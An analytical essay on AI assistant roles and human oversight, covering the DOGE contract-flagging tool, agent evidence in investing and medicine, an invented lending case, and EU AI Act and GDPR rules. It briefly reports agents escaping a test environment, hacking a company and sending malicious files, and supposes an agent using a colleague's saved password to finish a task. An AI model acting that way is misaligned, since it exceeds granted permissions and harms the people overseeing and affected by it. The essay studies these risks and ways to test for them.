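In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), built a tool that used OpenAI models to label contracts "MUNCHABLE" if the VA could supposedly do without them. According to ProPublica, which obtained the code, he had no experience in government or health care and finished the first version on his second day.

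The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each document, and they valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica also found that the clarifications added to the prompt in response to past errors dealt only with contracts the model had failed to flag, not with those it had flagged wrongly.

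Accounts differ on how much the labels determined the outcome. Lavingia said he gave VA employees a list with the "munchable" contracts at the top, and that no contract ended without human review. The department described "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by its staff, including specialists responsible for the contracts. But employees told ProPublica that in an earlier round, before Lavingia's tool existed, they sometimes had little time to defend a contract. One recalled having a few hours, and an email limited the justification to 255 characters. If the reviews of the flagged contracts were as rushed, a wrong label would often have determined whether a contract ended.

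The published numbers aren't enough to settle this. ProPublica confirmed that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list. The department counts nearly 600 cancellations in total, and Senate Democrats count 655. If the department had chosen 600 of its 76,000 contracts at random, about 600 × 2,000/76,000 ≈ 16 would have been on the list. Two dozen is only a minimum, because the department hasn't released a reliable list of cancellations. But the tool clearly did determine which contracts staff had to defend.

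In a similar case that reached court, DOGE's Justin Fox sent ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities. According to court exhibits in the American Historical Association's *Important Win in NEH Lawsuit*, he asked whether each related "at all" to diversity, equity and inclusion, and required an answer that began with yes or no. The First Amendment Encyclopedia recounts that the endowment's acting chair, relying on information from subordinates, then cancelled some 1,400 grants. That is more than Fox had submitted, so ChatGPT's answers can't have been the only basis. In May 2026 a federal judge found the cancellations unconstitutional. PBS reports that the judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and refused to let the government blame it for the sorting.

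### Chained steps and new tools

The VA tool also shows what can go wrong when one model step feeds another and no person sees the output in between. The first step extracted details such as the contract's number and value, and the second decided whether the contract was munchable. For one contract, the first step returned "not found" in every field. The second step flagged it anyway, on the grounds that nothing showed it to be essential. The contract covered maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. Anyone who had seen the "not found" entries would have had good reason to open the document.

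Errors also build up from one step to the next. ITPro's *'LLMs are unreliable delegates'* reports that Microsoft researchers found models handling documents on a user's behalf introduce "sparse but severe errors" that compound over long interactions. If each of five steps leaves the important facts intact 98% of the time, about one case in ten (1 − 0.98⁵) reaches the doctor with an important fact altered.

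The last way an assistant's role can widen is through the tools it is given. A hospital might connect its summariser to the bed system so that it can report which intensive care units have space. If the same login can also reserve a bed, the assistant needs only one more instruction to carry out a transfer. Later someone lets it draft transfer requests, and eventually send routine ones without asking.

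Agents can also take actions that nobody meant to allow. *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI* (Tilo, 2026) describes two incidents from this year. OpenAI confirmed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that an agent had sent malicious files to real people during a safety test. A ward assistant is very different from either experiment, but the incidents are a reason to give it a read-only login.

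### Why tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that developers build advanced AI as a tool rather than an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and shows it to the driver, who decides whether to follow it. A tool AI would likewise calculate which action best serves a stated goal, then explain the calculation and the alternatives to a person.

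Karnofsky's tool is less restricted than the four roles because it names the best action. It stops after selecting an action, while a researcher or summariser is supposed to stop before selecting one.

The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. First, having a person approve every action is slow and expensive, so a business that lets its system act without approval will outcompete one that doesn't. Second, agents are better even at purely intellectual work, because they can choose what to read, what to calculate and when to stop.

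Developments over the past few years have largely supported Branwen's argument. The first widely used chatbots answered from their training alone, and developers then enabled them to search, use code and work through long sequences of steps. Deep research and coding agents, which use each result to choose their next step, are more useful than a model that must answer in one go.

However, of Branwen's two reasons, only the economic one supports removing the person from the choice of action. A research agent gets the intellectual benefit by choosing its own searches, which requires no power over the patient. The economic reason is strong in high-speed trading, where waiting for a person can lose the whole profit, but weak in the transfer case, where a few minutes of the doctor's thought add little to a ninety-minute journey. It gets stronger when one doctor has sixty such decisions to make.

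### The case against keeping the person in charge

The best argument for letting the role widen is that people often make the model's decisions worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published from 2020 to 2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

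| Comparison | g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 (not significant) |
| The same, where the person was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people, but when the AI was better than the person, adding the person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation. These were the worst results, and this situation becomes more common as models improve.

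Goh and colleagues found this with a language model in a medical trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). They gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

Chess went through the same change. In a 2005 tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move, so a person and a program together are no longer better than the program alone.

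Human checking can introduce errors. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions, so a physicist with a veto would have rejected correct work.

Suppose a model would choose correctly for 95 of 100 patients, and a doctor with a bounded assistant would do so for 88. Keeping the choice with the doctor then means seven more wrong decisions, and defenders of bounded roles should be able to tell those patients what they got in return.

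The evidence counts less against bounded roles than against AI recommendations that a person may overrule. In many of the experiments in the meta-analysis, the AI gave an answer and the person accepted or rejected it, an arrangement the four roles exclude. In Goh's trial, somebody had already examined the patient and written up the case. In a 2025 follow-up, the same group asked doctors how to manage patients, which is closer to the transfer decision. Doctors with GPT-4 did better than doctors without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone. TheoPhysEval consists of well-defined calculations, so it mainly supports trusting a model as a coder.

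### Which replies survive better models

All of these comparisons also need an agreed right answer. The rules of chess define a win, but no rule sets how many percentage points of survival the patient's wish to stay near her family is worth. The same advice from a model could be right for a patient who wants every chance of recovery and wrong for her. A better model may predict her wishes more accurately, but a prediction doesn't give her a say, and the doctor can ask her, so better models do little to weaken this reply. The reply doesn't apply when nobody disputes the goal, as in working out which ambulance can arrive soonest.

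Accountability is also still a reason to limit the assistant's role, though a weaker one than people often assume. Someone must be able to explain the decision to the family, correct it and face consequences for negligence, and a model can't do the last of these. But a hospital already answers for laboratory machines whose results no doctor recalculates, and it could answer for an automated choice in the same way. Accountability requires a responsible person or institution. It is a reason for a doctor to make the choice herself only if she forms her own view, which she may not do if she defers to the assistant.

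The argument that people can spot unusual cases weakens most as models improve. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Similarly, the doctor may know that the mountain road has iced over. But people tend to see exceptions where there are none. If there are two options and the model is right 95% of the time, overruling it helps only if it is wrong in more than half of the cases the doctor picks, or more than ten times as often as usual. If the model is right 99% of the time, it has to be wrong in those cases more than fifty times as often as usual. Connecting the model to more information, such as road reports, shrinks her advantage further.

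Correlated errors are harder to fix. Suppose doctors make the wrong choice for 100 of 1,000 patients, for many different reasons, while a model used at every hospital makes the wrong choice for only 50, all of whom have the same uncommon lung disease. The model does less harm in total. But disagreement among doctors tends to expose mistakes, whereas identical answers from every hospital look like confirmation. Even if better models make fewer errors, each remaining error spreads further as more hospitals use them. A human reviewer can catch such errors only by judging independently.

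The case for a boundary is therefore strongest where values conflict, and it weakens most where the answer can be checked and everybody wants the same thing. A hospital could reasonably let an agent book the ambulance after the doctor has chosen, and later let it choose the route if its record on past journeys is better than the dispatchers'. The hospital should test each change beforehand, rewrite the role description to include it, and set a date for review, so that the role never widens by habit.

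### Microsoft's attempt to hold the line in the model

A developer can also try to build restraint into the model itself. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. The code's "single overriding objective" is that humans keep meaningful control over AI. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that the code bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail the task rather than work around the rules.

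Suppose the doctor asks an agent to arrange the transfer, but the agent's login can't reserve a bed. An agent trained mainly to finish tasks might use a colleague's saved password instead. Under Microsoft's rule, it should stop and report the problem. The doctor loses a few minutes and learns that the task needs a permission nobody has granted.

The rule addresses the route by which agents gain power to act, but it does little about the other routes. A model that answers "what would you do?" breaks no rule unless the hospital has written one. A ward can turn "high priority" into a cut-off without any misconduct by the model. Models also sometimes break constraints that they can restate, so training them on a code can't guarantee that they will follow it. Microsoft uses further safeguards alongside the code, and Tilo quotes its list, which includes classifiers, monitoring and deployment controls.

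The draft had not yet shaped any model when Microsoft released it. The company opened a six-week consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Branwen's economic argument suggests that the rule will then come under commercial pressure, because some customers will prefer a model that completes the task. Before buying such a model, a hospital can test it by setting tasks that the model can complete only by exceeding its permissions, then counting how often it stops.

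## A lending and investing decision divided step by step

Branwen's economic argument is weaker in private lending than in high-speed trading, because a fund usually has weeks to decide on a loan and can't easily get out of it after signing.

In this invented example, a fund considers lending a packaging company $50 million for five years at 9%, which means $4.5 million a year in interest. The company's annual cash flow, the money left after running costs, is $9 million. Its coverage, which is cash flow divided by interest, is therefore 9/4.5 = 2.0, and the fund requires at least 1.5. But $4 million of the cash flow comes from one customer, whose contract ends in year two. If that customer leaves, coverage falls to 5/4.5, or about 1.1.

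At 1.1 the company can still pay, but a further 10% drop in cash flow would use up the whole margin. The fund has little to gain from this risk, since it never earns more than the interest. If the company defaulted and the fund got back 60% of its money, it would lose $20 million, more than four years of interest.

### How the contract disappears

The researcher searches several hundred documents supplied by the company and reports the contract and its end date. The summariser condenses the findings to two pages that accurately mention "long-standing relationships with major customers" but leave out the end date. The coder gets the two pages and three years of accounts. Revenue was steady in those years, so the program holds it constant and calculates coverage of 2.0 for all five years.

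The critic gets the same two pages, the calculation, and the committee's draft decision to lend. It objects that the company may depend on a few customers. The committee has read that objection about almost every borrower, so it approves the loan.

The fund had the crucial fact at the first step but lost it at the second. Controls at any step could have recovered it.

| Step | What went wrong | Control | What people would have seen |
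|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | It passed the contract only to the summariser | A list, sent straight to the committee, of every contract worth over 10% of revenue | The end date, in a list of a few lines |
| Summariser | It dropped the end date | A fixed heading for "largest customers and contract end dates", and a software-made list of unused passages | The date under the heading, or the contract among the unused passages |
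| Coder | It held revenue constant | An assumption sheet with a line for each large customer in each year, and a run without each of them | A coverage of 1.1 from year three |
| Critic | It read only the summary and the calculation | Access to the original documents, and a source for every objection | An objection that cites the contract |
| Committee | It saw only the 2.0 | One member reads the largest contracts, and the committee explains in writing how the company would pay in its worst year | A question that nobody could answer from the two pages |

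The fixed heading probably takes the least effort of these controls, because it needs only a minute of an analyst's time and catches the error before anyone has built a calculation on it. Some other controls would have missed the error. Checking the summary's links would have shown that every statement was supported, and a second program built from the same two pages would also have returned 2.0.

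The coder could have helped without knowing about the contract, by calculating that coverage reaches the 1.5 limit when cash flow falls 25%, to $6.75 million. A committee that sees this figure can ask what might cut cash flow by a quarter, and somebody would then look at the customers. A single "expected" figure would have hidden the danger. If the customer has a 75% chance of renewing, expected cash flow is $8 million and coverage is 1.8, which passes. But actual coverage will be 2.0 if the customer stays and 1.1, which is below the limit, if the customer leaves.

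Several controls protect the fund better than one only if they can fail separately. Suppose the unused-passages list, the assumption sheet and the critic would each catch the contract 70% of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³). If the person filling in the sheet and the critic both rely on the summary, they will tend to miss whatever it omits, and the chance that all three controls miss the contract could be close to 30%.

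### What the committee writes in its own words

Once the committee knows about the contract, it still has to choose. The coder can calculate the effects of different terms, as long as it doesn't rank them.

| Terms | Annual interest | Coverage if the customer stays | Coverage if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million at 9% | $4.5 million | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| $50 million at 11% | $5.5 million | 1.6 | 0.9 |
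| $37 million at 9% | $3.3 million | 2.7 | 1.5 |

Charging a higher interest rate for the extra risk would increase that risk, because the company then couldn't cover its interest if the customer left. Another option is to lend the full $50 million and require the company to repay $13 million if the customer leaves. A good critic would point out that the company has at most $4.5 million a year left after interest. It could save only $9 million by the end of year two, so it would have to find at least $4 million more just after losing its best customer.

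The choice depends on how likely the committee thinks renewal is, how much loss the fund's own investors would accept and whether the company would take a smaller loan. Each member should write a one-line view before seeing the models' output. After the discussion, a named member should write the decision without a model's help. It should cover the terms, how the company would pay in its worst year, the assumption that matters most, the answer to the strongest objection and what would change the committee's mind. For example:

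"We will lend $37 million, not $50 million. The largest customer brings in $4 million of the company's $9 million cash flow and can leave in year two. We expect it to renew, but we won't depend on that. With a $37 million loan, the company could cover its interest 1.5 times without this customer. We would lend the rest if the customer signed for five more years. One of us thinks we are being too cautious and will lose the deal."

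A committee that had accepted the summary might have written, "Coverage is strong at 2.0 times and the main risks are manageable." Anyone could write that after reading one page, so it is no evidence that the committee formed its own view.

### How investment firms draw the line

Some large hedge funds describe a similar division of work. According to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*, which retells a Business Insider report from October 2026, Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams, which study individual companies, to use AI to challenge ideas and prepare for meetings. These uses resemble the critic and summariser roles, but Citadel doesn't want the teams to have AI formulate an investment thesis independently. Greg Bond, Man Group's chief investment officer, warned of "cognitive surrender", the term that Shaw and Nave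 use.

But some Citadel teams have also built AI versions of themselves that can do independent research. This is hard to reconcile with the advice unless a person still forms the thesis. An AI copy may also be a poor critic, because it will probably share its team's blind spots. Citadel and Bridgewater both stressed the risk of agents acting outside their limits. Citadel's interim technology chief, Andrew Janian, described strict controls that keep agents inside designated environments, and Bridgewater's Aaron Linksy called the security and operational risks an unresolved challenge. These are executives' accounts of policy, given at a conference, and they don't show what staff do when they are busy.

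For some of its trading, Man Group has people approve each trading model instead of each trade. The Transcript Desk's *One of the World's Largest Hedge Funds on Its 86x Growth* summarises an interview in which two of the firm's executives said a system of research agents had produced 15 to 20 trading models, all approved by people. Reviewers can spend days on each of 20 models, which they couldn't do for each trade. Their review has to be very good, because one approved model may place thousands of orders. As with the 16 versions of the trading rule, they also need to know how many models the agents tried.

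Survey estimates of how common AI is in investing differ because they cover different uses. *Front‑office Gen AI adoption shifts from ‘if’ to ‘when’*, from the Alternative Investment Management Association (AIMA), a trade body for hedge funds and similar firms, reports that 95% of fund managers in its 2025 survey used generative AI in their work. The consultancy Mercer asked 131 managers more specific questions in early 2026. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports that 55% had AI in at least one investment process, but only 5% used it for autonomous or semi-autonomous decisions about recommendations or trades. Only 8% reported better returns as a measurable benefit, while 69% reported greater efficiency.

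Morningstar, which rates investment funds, reached a much lower count in June 2026, finding meaningful AI integration in fewer than 20 firms across roughly 3,200 strategies. It searched notes that its analysts had written since 2019, according to *AI in Active Fund Management* (2026). This search would find firms where AI is central to the investment process, but could easily miss one whose analysts use a chatbot for first drafts. Most of the firms it found had long experience with quantitative methods, so the count probably reflects older machine learning as well as generative AI.

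Morningstar's *How Active Fund Managers Are Using Generative AI* also draws on interviews from early 2026. Most managers who pick individual companies used a general-purpose tool for the first pass of research and left the investment decision to people.

### Who will be able to check the work in ten years

Junior analysts also learn by doing the first pass of research. Someone who has read two hundred customer contracts knows to look for the end date. Morningstar describes an "oversight trap" in which AI increases the need for people who can verify research while taking over the tasks that used to train them. The senior analysts best placed to catch AI's errors are also the ones whose time it is meant to free.

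Portfolio managers seem less worried about themselves. Toulon reports in *Portfolio managers are safe from AI. Analysts are not* that 74% of respondents to a later AIMA survey thought portfolio managers were the least likely to feel the impact of generative AI, and nobody thought they were the most exposed. Analysts ranked close behind administrative staff among the most exposed. AIMA's report suggests that firms may need new ways to give future portfolio managers the experience that develops judgement. These are opinions about the future from people with a stake in it, and the survey didn't measure anyone's skill.

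A lending fund could deal with part of this problem by having a junior analyst read the documents and write a summary before seeing the model's on one loan in five. The analyst would get the training, and the fund could compare the two summaries to see what the model leaves out. This would cost several days of salary per loan, which is small compared with a possible loss of $20 million.

### Agents that choose the portfolio

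There is also evidence for giving AI more of the decision. JPMorgan's strategists built eight agents that move money between investments as market conditions change. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic classify the economy into regimes such as stagflation, and the agents set the allocation to match, according to EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation*. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Says Its AI Investors Beat Traditional Portfolios in Tests* reports that in backtests, which replay past markets, all eight beat both a traditional portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based model. The strategists cautioned in July 2026 that this doesn't prove AI can consistently outperform, and they were "wary" of handing allocation decisions to an agent.

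*The Self-Driving Portfolio* (Ang, Azimbayev and Kim, 2026) goes further, using 44 specialised agents that forecast returns, build portfolios by 21 competing methods, then criticise and vote on each other's work. The investor oversees the analysis instead of doing it. All three authors work at companies they co-founded, so they may have a commercial interest in the idea. An investor who oversees the agents without a view of her own is in the same position as Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, who approves what she is given.

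A more modest case comes from a CFA Institute blog post, *Most Asset Managers Already 'Use AI.' Few Turn It Into Alpha* (2026). Its author runs a live portfolio with nine "digital analysts" and admits that two of the year's better calls, both on large but easily overlooked companies, came from an AI screening model. This is a good argument for using AI as a researcher that searches widely, and a person can still make the final choice.

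A backtest can't establish that an agent has skill, even if nothing from the future leaks into it, because anyone who holds stocks in a rising market tends to make money. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) had six models trade 56 large American stocks through a rally, a bear market and a crash, showing them each headline only after its publication. Wang then split each return into the part that came from exposure to the market and to styles such as growth stocks, and the remainder, called alpha, which might reflect skill.

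None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the return. The agents' choices did about as well as random stocks from the same sector on the same day: their average percentile was 54, and chance would give 50. Two runs of the same model with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so one impressive run is weak evidence of skill. The six models were small and mid-size, and stronger ones may do better.

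The comparison with a 60/40 portfolio has a similar weakness. An agent that held more than 60% in stocks during a long rise in the market would win without any insight. Because all eight winning agents replayed the same history, they are also much weaker evidence than eight separate successes. The comparison also leaves out the alternative that matters most for dividing the work, a strategist who uses the same models for research, coding and criticism.

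Live results have been less encouraging. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) tested several kinds of AI trading in backtests, then with simulated money in current markets, and finally with real money. Strong backtest results didn't reliably carry over, and no method consistently beat the market in live trading. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) followed two groups of agents that users had set up, including 3,505 that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Neither group showed any ability to predict the direction of prices. Cryptocurrency is unusually volatile, so these results are less informative about a pension fund's allocation.

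Wang's agents were much better at following instructions. Adding one line to the prompt, an instruction to hold 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, cut a GPT-based agent's share in stocks by 30 points and did so in all six pairs of runs. This supports giving AI assistants a wider role in carrying out decisions a person has already made, but gives little support for involving them more in making those decisions.

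A lending fund would find it even harder to learn whether an agent chooses well. Suppose 4% of its loans default and an agent would cut that to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the fund would need about 1,140 loans decided by people and as many decided by the agent. At 20 loans a year, filling each group would take 57 years. The fund therefore has to decide what to let an agent do without waiting for a track record. It has to judge the agent's reasoning loan by loan, which requires people who understand the loans.

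### Investors with no committee

A private investor has no analyst to read the contract and no colleague who might disagree. Estimates of how many private investors use AI depend heavily on the question asked. In eToro's August 2025 survey, 19% used AI tools to pick or alter investments, up from 13% a year before, according to FX News Group's *eToro survey reveals retail investors increasingly adopt AI tools*. In an Investing.com survey of 938 Americans, 62% had used AI to help with investment decisions, as Hedge Fund Alpha's *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026) reports. Jones (2026), in *Half of investors have used AI for investment advice, finds poll*, reports that around six in ten UK investors would be comfortable letting AI choose where to invest their money.

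AI agents can already trade on customers' behalf. PYMNTS reports that Robinhood began letting customers connect such agents in May 2026, and Coinbase did so in June.

The best evidence on how AI advice affects such investors comes from Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*. In their online experiment, people chose how much of 100 units of money to invest in each of six periods, and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. Fund A charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end. Fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The money working for the investor in each period is therefore

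(amount − purchase charge) × (1 − final fee).

For someone who invests 50, the figure is 48 × 0.91 = 43.7 with fund A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.7 with fund B. For someone who invests 100, it is 89.2 with A and 91.2 with B. The index multiplies both figures equally, so the better fund for a given amount is the same whatever the market does.

Some participants could chat with an adviser before choosing. The researchers secretly assigned each adviser either the better or the worse fund to promote. The chatbot ran on GPT-5 mini. The table shows how many people chose the better fund.

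| Adviser | Promoting the better fund | Promoting the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant, paid commission | 80% | 49% |
| Self-described financial adviser, paid commission | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot helped or harmed investors depending on its instructions, and its effect in either direction was larger than that of untrained human advisers. The gap between the chatbot and professional advisers was smaller and mostly not statistically significant, partly because only 200 investors talked to a professional.

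The bad advice didn't come from a lack of knowledge, since the same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers asked it neutrally. Telling investors that the bank might profit from their choice didn't weaken the chatbot's influence. The chatbot also misled people on a choice that most got right without advice. Among those who had invested enough for fund B to be better, 88% chose correctly unaided, but only 48% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the other fund.

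The experiment used fictitious funds and stakes of a few pounds, so people might be more careful with their own savings. They might also be less careful, since real fees are harder to compare. An AI assistant would be safer here as a coder than as an adviser. An investor can ask it to calculate what each fund leaves after fees, then check two lines of arithmetic. The experiment didn't test this use, and the calculation helps only if it includes every fee.

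Chatting with an AI tool may also make investors overrate their ability. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, gave people company results to analyse with a fictional tool called FinGPT. Some typed questions and watched the answers appear word by word, while others saw the same questions and answers on a fixed page. Those who chatted rated their unaided ability higher but did worse on a quiz about the material. In a further experiment, chatting raised people's view of their ability when the task was complex, which made them more willing to invest. On a committee, a colleague may ask an overconfident member for her reasons. A private investor may not have that check, but can write down a reason before opening the chat, ask for the case against it in a new session and wait a day before buying.

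### What financial supervisors expect of human review

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 666 investors aged 18 to 40. *Charlotte Hill Discusses FCA Findings on Young Investors*, from the law firm Katten, reports that 56% trusted AI tools for help with investing, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 38% thought it acceptable to invest on the basis of AI output alone. But the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports that 86% understood the need to check an AI tool's sources. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% understood this need yet thought it acceptable to rely on AI output alone, so investors who know they should check may not do so.

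The FCA told investors to keep using their own judgement. It does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although it would probably regulate a tool built to give financial advice. An investor who asks a general-purpose chatbot to recommend a fund is therefore the only one checking the recommendation. About a third of people surveyed wrongly expected compensation if the advice turned out badly.

For firms, supervisors have mostly extended existing rules. Morningstar found no major regulator with AI-specific rules on managing fund portfolios. In the United States, the main guidance on financial models used to call for validation by staff independent of the developers. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), new guidance replaced it in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI as novel and rapidly evolving. The paper also describes a briefing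 on algorithmic trading from ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor. The briefing keeps firms fully responsible for algorithms they buy from others and extends expectations about governance and explainability to AI.

According to these accounts, supervisors have been clearer about who is responsible than about what a human reviewer must do. A lending committee could take full responsibility for the $50 million loan without opening the contract.

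Ren and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which a reviewer must reconstruct a single decision from the records alone, including what the model read, what it produced and where people intervened. None of the trading-agent studies they reviewed recorded everything this requires. Human approvals and overrides were the eighth most commonly kept of ten kinds of record. The most common was the agent's own reasoning, which Ren and colleagues treat as the weakest evidence because it can misstate why the agent acted.

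The lending fund could pass this test by keeping dated copies of the researcher's list of contracts, the two-page summary, the assumption sheet, the critic's objections and the committee's note. If the company defaulted in year four, an examiner could then see that the end date was in the researcher's list but missing from the summary, and check whether anyone on the committee had noticed.

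## Where law and professional rules draw the line

The lending fund's precautions are mostly voluntary. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude from this category tools that assess only companies' creditworthiness, even when an owner personally backs the loan.

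If the fund used the same four roles to decide on one person's mortgage, both the AI Act and data protection law would apply. Each has its own test for distinguishing assistance from decision-making, as do US medical software rules and English guidance for judges. The AI Act's test depends mainly on a tool's purpose, while the data protection test depends on how people use the output. The US test depends on whether a doctor can check the basis of a recommendation, and the English test depends on the judge's written reasons.

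### The AI Act's exemptions

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating a person's creditworthiness, helping officials examine asylum claims and helping judges research or apply the law. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a system with a listed use is exempt from the high-risk duties if its purpose is to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed folders;
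- improve the result of human work that is already complete;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching documents.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or reliability.

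Having a person approve the output isn't enough for an exemption. Under the draft guidelines, human involvement matters only as evidence that the tool's task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work. A bank therefore can't exempt a credit-scoring model by having a loan officer sign every refusal.

The guidelines give examples close to all four roles.

| Role | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk |
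|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Gives a benefits official the relevant laws and internal guidelines | Picks precedents for a judge by analysing the facts of the case |
| Summariser | Writes a neutral summary of an asylum interview | Assesses credibility, or links the claimant's statements to the legal rules |
| Coder | Turns unstructured documents into structured data | Calculates a person's credit score |
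| Critic | Compares a judge's draft with the case file and lists factual questions it leaves open | Suggests how the judge should answer those questions |

The coder role is the most likely to lose its exemption, because most useful calculations about a person involve evaluating that person. Estimating a named borrower's chance of default is profiling, although calculating the packaging company's coverage ratio isn't. Estimating the patient's risk of deteriorating on the road is probably profiling too, since it predicts her health. Medical tools can also be classed as high-risk as regulated products, and the four exemptions don't apply in that case.

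The researcher role is a doubtful case because it involves judging what is relevant. Under the guidelines, labelling material "useful" or "less useful" is more than a procedural task. An assistant that opens 12 of 200 search results has made a similar judgement without labelling anything.

The summariser's exemption depends on the word "neutral". Both summaries of the print-shop owner's interview might qualify, since neither adds facts, assesses her credibility or mentions the law, yet they favour opposite outcomes. The Home Office's own tools are outside the EU's rules. The guidelines are more cautious about courts. They treat plain transcription of a hearing as outside the high-risk class, but suggest that this could change if the AI system also summarised or selected the key arguments.

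The critic fits the second exemption well because it works on a draft that the judge has already written. But the guidelines also require that an improvement not change the rights or legal position of the people affected, and a critic is useful partly because it sometimes changes a decision. The example of the judge's draft makes sense only if a change the judge makes after reading a question counts as the judge's own. The final guidelines should make this explicit.

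Tools that would be exempt on their own can also lose their exemptions when combined. The guidelines describe a system for repetitive court claims that extracts the facts, finds similar past cases and suggests text for the decision. A tool that only extracted and grouped the facts could be exempt, but the combined system is high-risk because its joint output may influence the outcome. The same reasoning would apply to a mortgage lender whose summariser feeds a scoring model. The European Commission extends this reasoning to agents that work through linked actions.

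Providers, the companies that supply these systems, decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons and register the system, and national authorities can reclassify it and impose penalties. The guidelines are not binding. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

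### Oversight duties from December 2027

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

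These requirements are sensible, but they concern only what a reviewer is able to do. A well-trained loan officer with a working override button may still approve every output without reading it.

The duties are also not yet in force for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, duties for the listed uses, such as credit and asylum, move from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the delayed standards, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

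### When a score is itself the decision

EU data protection law already applies to the mortgage. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22* lists the exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has given explicit consent, or EU or national law allows it.

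The leading case on what counts as a decision is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A bank refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a score for how likely she was to meet her payments. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. The CJEU held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

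The court relied on the German court's factual finding that a poor SCHUFA score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that human involvement at the bank made no difference if staff nearly always followed the score.

The test depends on how the score is used because a test based on labels would leave borrowers unprotected. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score counted only as preparation, SCHUFA would have made no decision and would owe OQ no such explanation. The bank couldn't give her one either, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

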